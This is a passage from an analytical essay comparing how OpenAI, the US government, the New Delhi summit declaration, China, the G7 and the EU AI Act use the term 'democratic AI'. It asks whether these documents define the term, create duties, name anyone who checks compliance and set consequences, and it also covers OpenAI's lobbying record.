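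OpenAI set three principles for the work. People in authorised institutions, not AI, should judge whether government conduct is lawful. Reviewers should be able to trace how AI contributed to a decision, and should have AI tools of their own. OpenAI plans to test tools that show reviewers what officials asked a model, what it answered and which other software it used. The tools should work with rival companies' models where possible, and the institutions will keep control of the evidence and findings.

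This could help an inspector find out why an intelligence agency put someone under surveillance. It is less relevant to decisions about release, because the tools are for examining how officials used AI, while the House members wanted to know why officials had stopped other people from using it. Commerce could have answered their questions with a legal explanation and a set of test results, without new software.

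In the August announcement, OpenAI set out plans for the following year. It didn't name any oversight body that had accepted the money or agreed to try a tool, and it didn't explain how it would divide the $5 million between training and credits for its own products. OpenAI said it would judge the initiative by whether reviewers can do their jobs better and the public has stronger reasons for trust, but it set no measure for either.

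## What company and government documents commit their authors to

The House members who questioned the Fable order could point to a statute and ask whether officials had followed it. Someone who accuses a company or government of betraying "democratic AI" needs a text to hold it to in the same way. How useful a text is for this depends on whether it defines "democratic", whether it creates a duty, who checks compliance, and what happens after a breach. Most documents that use the word don't specify who checks compliance or set a penalty, with the EU's AI Act as the main exception.

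### Washington's plan and order

*America's AI Action Plan*, the Trump administration's strategy of July 2025, does not contain the words "democratic" or "democracy". The administration proposed to turn America's lead into "an enduring global alliance". The full text, which Chiang reproduces, offers American chips, models and software to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", through deals that meet US-approved security requirements. The administration also wanted its diplomats to promote approaches to AI governance that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Under that heading it discussed only China's influence, so a Gulf monarchy could join the alliance without contradicting the plan.

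If allies sell rivals goods that American firms may not, the plan recommends using secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export controls to goods that other countries make with American technology. A Japanese toolmaker could therefore come under pressure for supplying China, but the plan sets no penalty for an ally that uses American AI to track opposition journalists.

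The plan cannot be enforced in court either. McDermott Will & Emery's *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”* calls its contents "nonbinding policy goals", and AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, notes that the plan applies mainly to the government rather than companies.

On the day the White House released the plan, President Trump signed an executive order that does create duties. *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025) gives the Commerce Department 90 days to set up a programme for exporting complete packages of American AI. It aims to get other countries to adopt American technologies, standards and "governance models", in order to strengthen ties with allies and secure America's "continued technological dominance". It does not describe those governance models or use the word "democratic".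 The department owes these duties to the president, because the order's final section denies everyone else any right they could enforce against the government.

### Who may sell, and to whom

In *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), published in April, the Commerce Department's International Trade Administration asked groups of companies to offer hardware, data systems, models, security and applications as a package. No member may come from or be controlled by a "country of concern". The owner of a closed model must normally be at least 51% American. An American firm may also adapt and support a foreign open-weight model, such as a French one, but not a Chinese one such as Alibaba's Qwen.

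These tests apply to the sellers, and the department set no democratic or human rights test for buyers. It said it could approve a package for any foreign market where that would advance the national interest. It added that a proposal would generally be stronger if American help could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and technology from a rival in a country of concern. A package for an autocracy considering Huawei could therefore score better than one for Norway, which might buy American anyway, and this follows the same logic as Lehane's "serviceable addressable market".

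The Commerce Secretary decides whether to approve a package after consulting three other departments and the White House science office. There is no fixed scoring formula. Approval doesn't guarantee an export licence, a loan or a sale. If a package contains too little American hardware, officials may ask for changes. The notice contains no procedure for removing a package because a buyer has misused it.

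The department received 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration (2026). In November it chose 33 consortia led by 19 companies, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. By then officials had renamed the programme the "American SI Exports Program" (SI stands for "Super Intelligence"). Stan (2026) writes in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that American commercial diplomats will offer the packages to foreign governments from a "menu", with faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the United States the global leader in "trusted SI". "Trusted" is a more accurate word than "democratic" for this programme, which examines who owns the suppliers and how they secure their systems.

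According to ITHome's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, the department announced the consortia on the same day it issued the rule, binding on exporters, that made American chips harder to buy in Brazil, a democracy.

OpenAI may soon gain from the same policy. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen AI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials planned to name OpenAI and Anthropic among the country's AI "national champions". Those named could get faster export licences, government support abroad and access to federal financing. A company that relies on these benefits will find it harder to tell Washington that a sale would breach its democratic principles.

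### What ninety countries endorsed in New Delhi

Governments that disagree about elections can agree to support "democratic" AI if "democratic" refers to access. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund endorsed a declaration with a section called "Democratizing AI Resources". They recognised the importance of making AI resources more affordable and accessible so that all countries could develop and use AI for their citizens (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026).

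They also took note of a separate document, the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, as "a voluntary and non-binding framework". In diplomatic language, "taking note" of a text means acknowledging it without adopting it. The charter is meant to promote access to basic AI resources, support locally relevant innovation and strengthen AI ecosystems "while respecting national laws". The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and does not define "democratic", name anyone to check progress, or set a consequence for ignoring the charter.

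China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Saudi Arabia all endorsed the agreement, as did the United States and Britain. Iran could endorse it without changing how it governs, because the text calls only for cooperation on technology. The Indian government can fairly reply that many of these countries would not have endorsed a stricter text, and that a country without chips gains more from a shared dataset than from a paragraph about elections. But then "wide access" would have described the agreement better, as the researchers who studied the word in technical papers recommended.

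IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes* lists 12 documents from the summit, including a set of commitments by frontier AI companies. Hindustan Times reported that these were also voluntary. In his keynote at the summit, Altman had asked for "something like the IAEA", the UN's nuclear agency, which conducts inspections under treaties. The national testing institutes that Lehane described hours later would only give advice, which companies could legally ignore.

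### Beijing, the G7 and Brussels

China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. The plan describes AI as a shared benefit that should reach developing countries, and it calls for respect for each state's sovereignty and a central role for the United Nations. Inclusion here concerns relations between states, so a project that gave Laos more computing power would count as inclusive even though Laotians cannot vote their government out. The plan is a proposal for cooperation and carries no penalties. The New Delhi declaration places a similar emphasis on access and sovereignty, which helps explain why Beijing could endorse it.

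Older texts by Western governments use "democratic" in its political sense. The Government of Canada's *Declaration of the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) includes a commitment to "promote and protect democratic values, processes and institutions". A separate item encourages investment in open datasets, open models and open-source software. Because the declaration separates the two meanings of "democratic AI", a reader can tell which one a government has neglected.

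The G7's voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, agreed in 2023 under the Hiroshima Process, uses "democratic" in the political sense. It asks companies not to build or deploy systems in ways that undermine democratic values. Companies can report on their own compliance through a scheme run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, but they can't be fined for falling short.

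The EU's AI Act of 2024 is binding law, meant to protect democracy alongside health, safety, fundamental rights and the rule of law. It does not define democracy, but it partly translates the idea into specific duties. For example, the Act classes AI systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk. Once those provisions apply, developers of such systems will have to manage the risks, document how the systems work and allow for human oversight. National authorities and the European Commission enforce the Act, with fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover for prohibited practices and up to 3% for breaches by developers of general-purpose models.

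The Act also applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe. A lawyer who wanted to stop a system from manipulating a Polish election would have a stronger legal basis in the Act than in any declaration about democratic AI. But the Act doesn't set rules on who should own the technology, and it gives Europeans no vote on what a model refuses. It protects existing democratic institutions from AI, which is a narrower aim than giving the public control over AI.

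### OpenAI's texts under the same questions

OpenAI has used the word in more ways than any of these governments. The table covers five documents from May 2025 to July 2026.

| Document | Defines "democratic"? | Duty OpenAI accepts | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI for Countries launch, May 2025 | Yes, through three examples | None specific | Nobody named for the principles | Nothing stated |
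| Localisation rules, February 2026 | No | Red lines everywhere; removal notices in ChatGPT | OpenAI, though outsiders can test ChatGPT | Nothing stated |
| Altman's principles, April 2026 | No, but promises "democratic processes" for key decisions | To explain changes to the principles | Nobody named | Nothing stated |
| Public policy agenda, June 2026 | No | None; lists the laws it supports | Nobody named, though lobbying is partly visible | Nothing stated |
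| National security principles, July 2026 | No | To refuse three kinds of use | OpenAI, with limited sight of secret work | OpenAI may narrow, suspend or end the partnership |

The only document that defines "democratic" creates no specific duty. The later documents are firmer about what OpenAI will refuse. Only the July principles state a consequence, which OpenAI would impose on its customer. None of the five documents gives an outsider a remedy against OpenAI.

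### From rival states to the hands of the few

The company's emphasis changed over these two years. In 2024 Altman asked readers to choose between a coalition led by the United States and authoritarian governments. In May 2025 Lehane told Axios that the world would have to "choose between democratic AI and autocratic [AI]", as quoted by Hendrix. Some American politicians had similar ideas. At a Senate hearing that week, Maria Cantwell called for a "tech NATO", in which "the five most sophisticated democracies and tech nations" would set the rules and recommend suppliers. Her proposal was stricter than Lehane's, which could have admitted a monarchy to its top tier.

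By 2026 the danger OpenAI stressed was concentrated power. Its June agenda explains "Democratization" in one sentence, as resisting AI's potential to concentrate power "in the hands of the few". The agenda does not use the phrase "democratic AI". It describes democracies as governments that help to broaden access and reduce risk, and does not mention a rival bloc to defeat.

OpenAI faces a stricter standard under the newer version, in which the danger is power in few hands. An American company is on the democratic side of a contest with China whatever it does at home, but OpenAI is among the few who hold this power, so people can judge its own size, contracts and lobbying by the newer standard. The agenda addresses the danger only partly. OpenAI supports AI training for workers and small businesses, and is open to public wealth funds and tax reform, which might spread the gains. It proposes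 nothing to increase competition among AI developers or limit their power, although it notes that its list of priorities is incomplete.

OpenAI still uses the older sense when it writes about security. Its July principles warn of authoritarian states gaining the advantage in AI. Lehane used both senses in one conversation in New Delhi, speaking of standards set "among democratic countries" and of "democratising access". The two are compatible in principle, since a coalition of democracies could also spread power at home. They conflict when a deal strengthens the coalition by making a ruler more powerful, as critics of the Gulf projects fear. None of these documents explains which should take priority in that case.

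### The laws OpenAI supports and opposes

After a firebomb attack on his home in 2026, Altman wrote that it was important "that the democratic process remains more powerful than companies". Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* quoted the statement with approval, then contrasted it with OpenAI's record. Legislation is a good test of the statement because elected bodies make it and it can bind OpenAI.

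OpenAI lobbied the EU to weaken the AI Act and lobbied against SB 1047, a California bill to set safety standards for frontier developers, which the governor vetoed. It also used a sheriff to deliver a subpoena to the home of a non-profit advocate for SB 53, a California measure requiring AI companies to be more transparent. The subpoena was part of an inquiry into whether Elon Musk was influencing non-profit groups. The Platformer columnist who lists these episodes disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI. That is a reason to check his interpretation, but the episodes are matters of fact.

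His most recent example was an Illinois bill that OpenAI reportedly backed. It would have protected developers from liability for serious harm if they had published safety reports and not caused the harm "recklessly or intentionally", so proving ordinary negligence would not have been enough to hold such developers liable. Suppose a developer carelessly skipped a standard test, and criminals used the model to shut down a hospital's computers. Under normal negligence rules, the hospital might win by showing that a reasonable company would have run the test. Under the bill, it would have to show something closer to the developer knowing about the danger and going ahead anyway, which is much harder to prove from outside the company.

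The bill would have given the public more information through published reports, but it would also have reduced injured people's ability to act on them. Such reports help a victim only if someone can act on them. A supporter could respond that unlimited liability might drive out smaller developers, and that the publication requirement would give the public something in return.

The June agenda, published after that column, is more favorable to regulation. OpenAI supports California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which it describes as combining public reporting, whistleblower protection and "enforceable accountability" for developers. Platformer gave no number for the liability bill, so its column doesn't show whether that bill is related to SB 315. OpenAI also wants Congress to require the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate the most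 capable models. It did not ask Congress to let the centre block a model that fails, a power Amodei wants a public agency to have.

In return, OpenAI supports federal pre-emption, which would stop states from regulating the same frontier risks once a comprehensive federal framework exists. Companies can reasonably want one set of rules instead of fifty. For a Californian voter, though, pre-emption would take authority from a state legislature that has already acted and leave it with a Congress that mostly has not. OpenAI's condition is that the federal framework be comprehensive, but Congress would decide what counts, and a later, weaker bill could still end the state rules. The administration's Action Plan also discourages state regulation. It recommends withholding federal AI funds from states with "burdensome" AI regulations, while promising not to interfere with prudent ones.

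OpenAI opposed stricter measures while legislators could still change them, and accepted some of the results. It says it was the first American company to sign the code of practice under the AI Act, which it had lobbied to weaken. Companies in a democracy normally lobby before a vote and comply afterwards, as Platformer partly conceded. The objection is to OpenAI's influence over the rules that would hold it to account. Altman's sentence doesn't address that, because a legislature can remain formally more powerful than a company that helps to write its bills.

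### Marketing, or something to enforce

Hendrix suspected in 2025 that OpenAI was presenting a commercial strategy as patriotism and might betray the principles it advertised. The charge is strongest against that year's definition of democratic AI, which appeared in an offer to sell data centres and which nobody had to check. Two weeks after the offer, OpenAI could launch Stargate UAE as "rooted in democratic values" without breaking any term that a critic could cite.

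Defenders of such language reply that a public promise gives critics something to hold a company to. There is evidence for this, since Platformer's column depends on Altman's own sentence and OpenAI rewrote part of its Pentagon contract within days of public criticism. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, can also treat a broken promise to customers as a deceptive practice, and has done so when companies ignored their own privacy policies. This applies only to specific claims, because regulators and courts generally treat vague praise of a product as sales talk.

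OpenAI's texts vary widely by that standard. In February, OpenAI promised a notice in each ChatGPT answer that leaves out content because a local law forbids it, so a researcher could show a breach by finding such an answer without a notice. No similar test exists for "long-standing democratic principles" or for resisting concentrated power. The reply therefore works for the localisation rules but hardly at all for the slogan, which is the part that appears in announcements.

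A partner government could close much of the gap by putting the wording into its contract with OpenAI. The Microsoft–G42 agreement shows that such terms can carry penalties, although its purpose is to keep technology from China. Norway or India could ask for similar penalties for breaking the July bans on unconstrained surveillance and fabricated evidence, along with an independent auditor and published findings. Abu Dhabi would have little reason to ask for these terms, so OpenAI would have to insist on them there.
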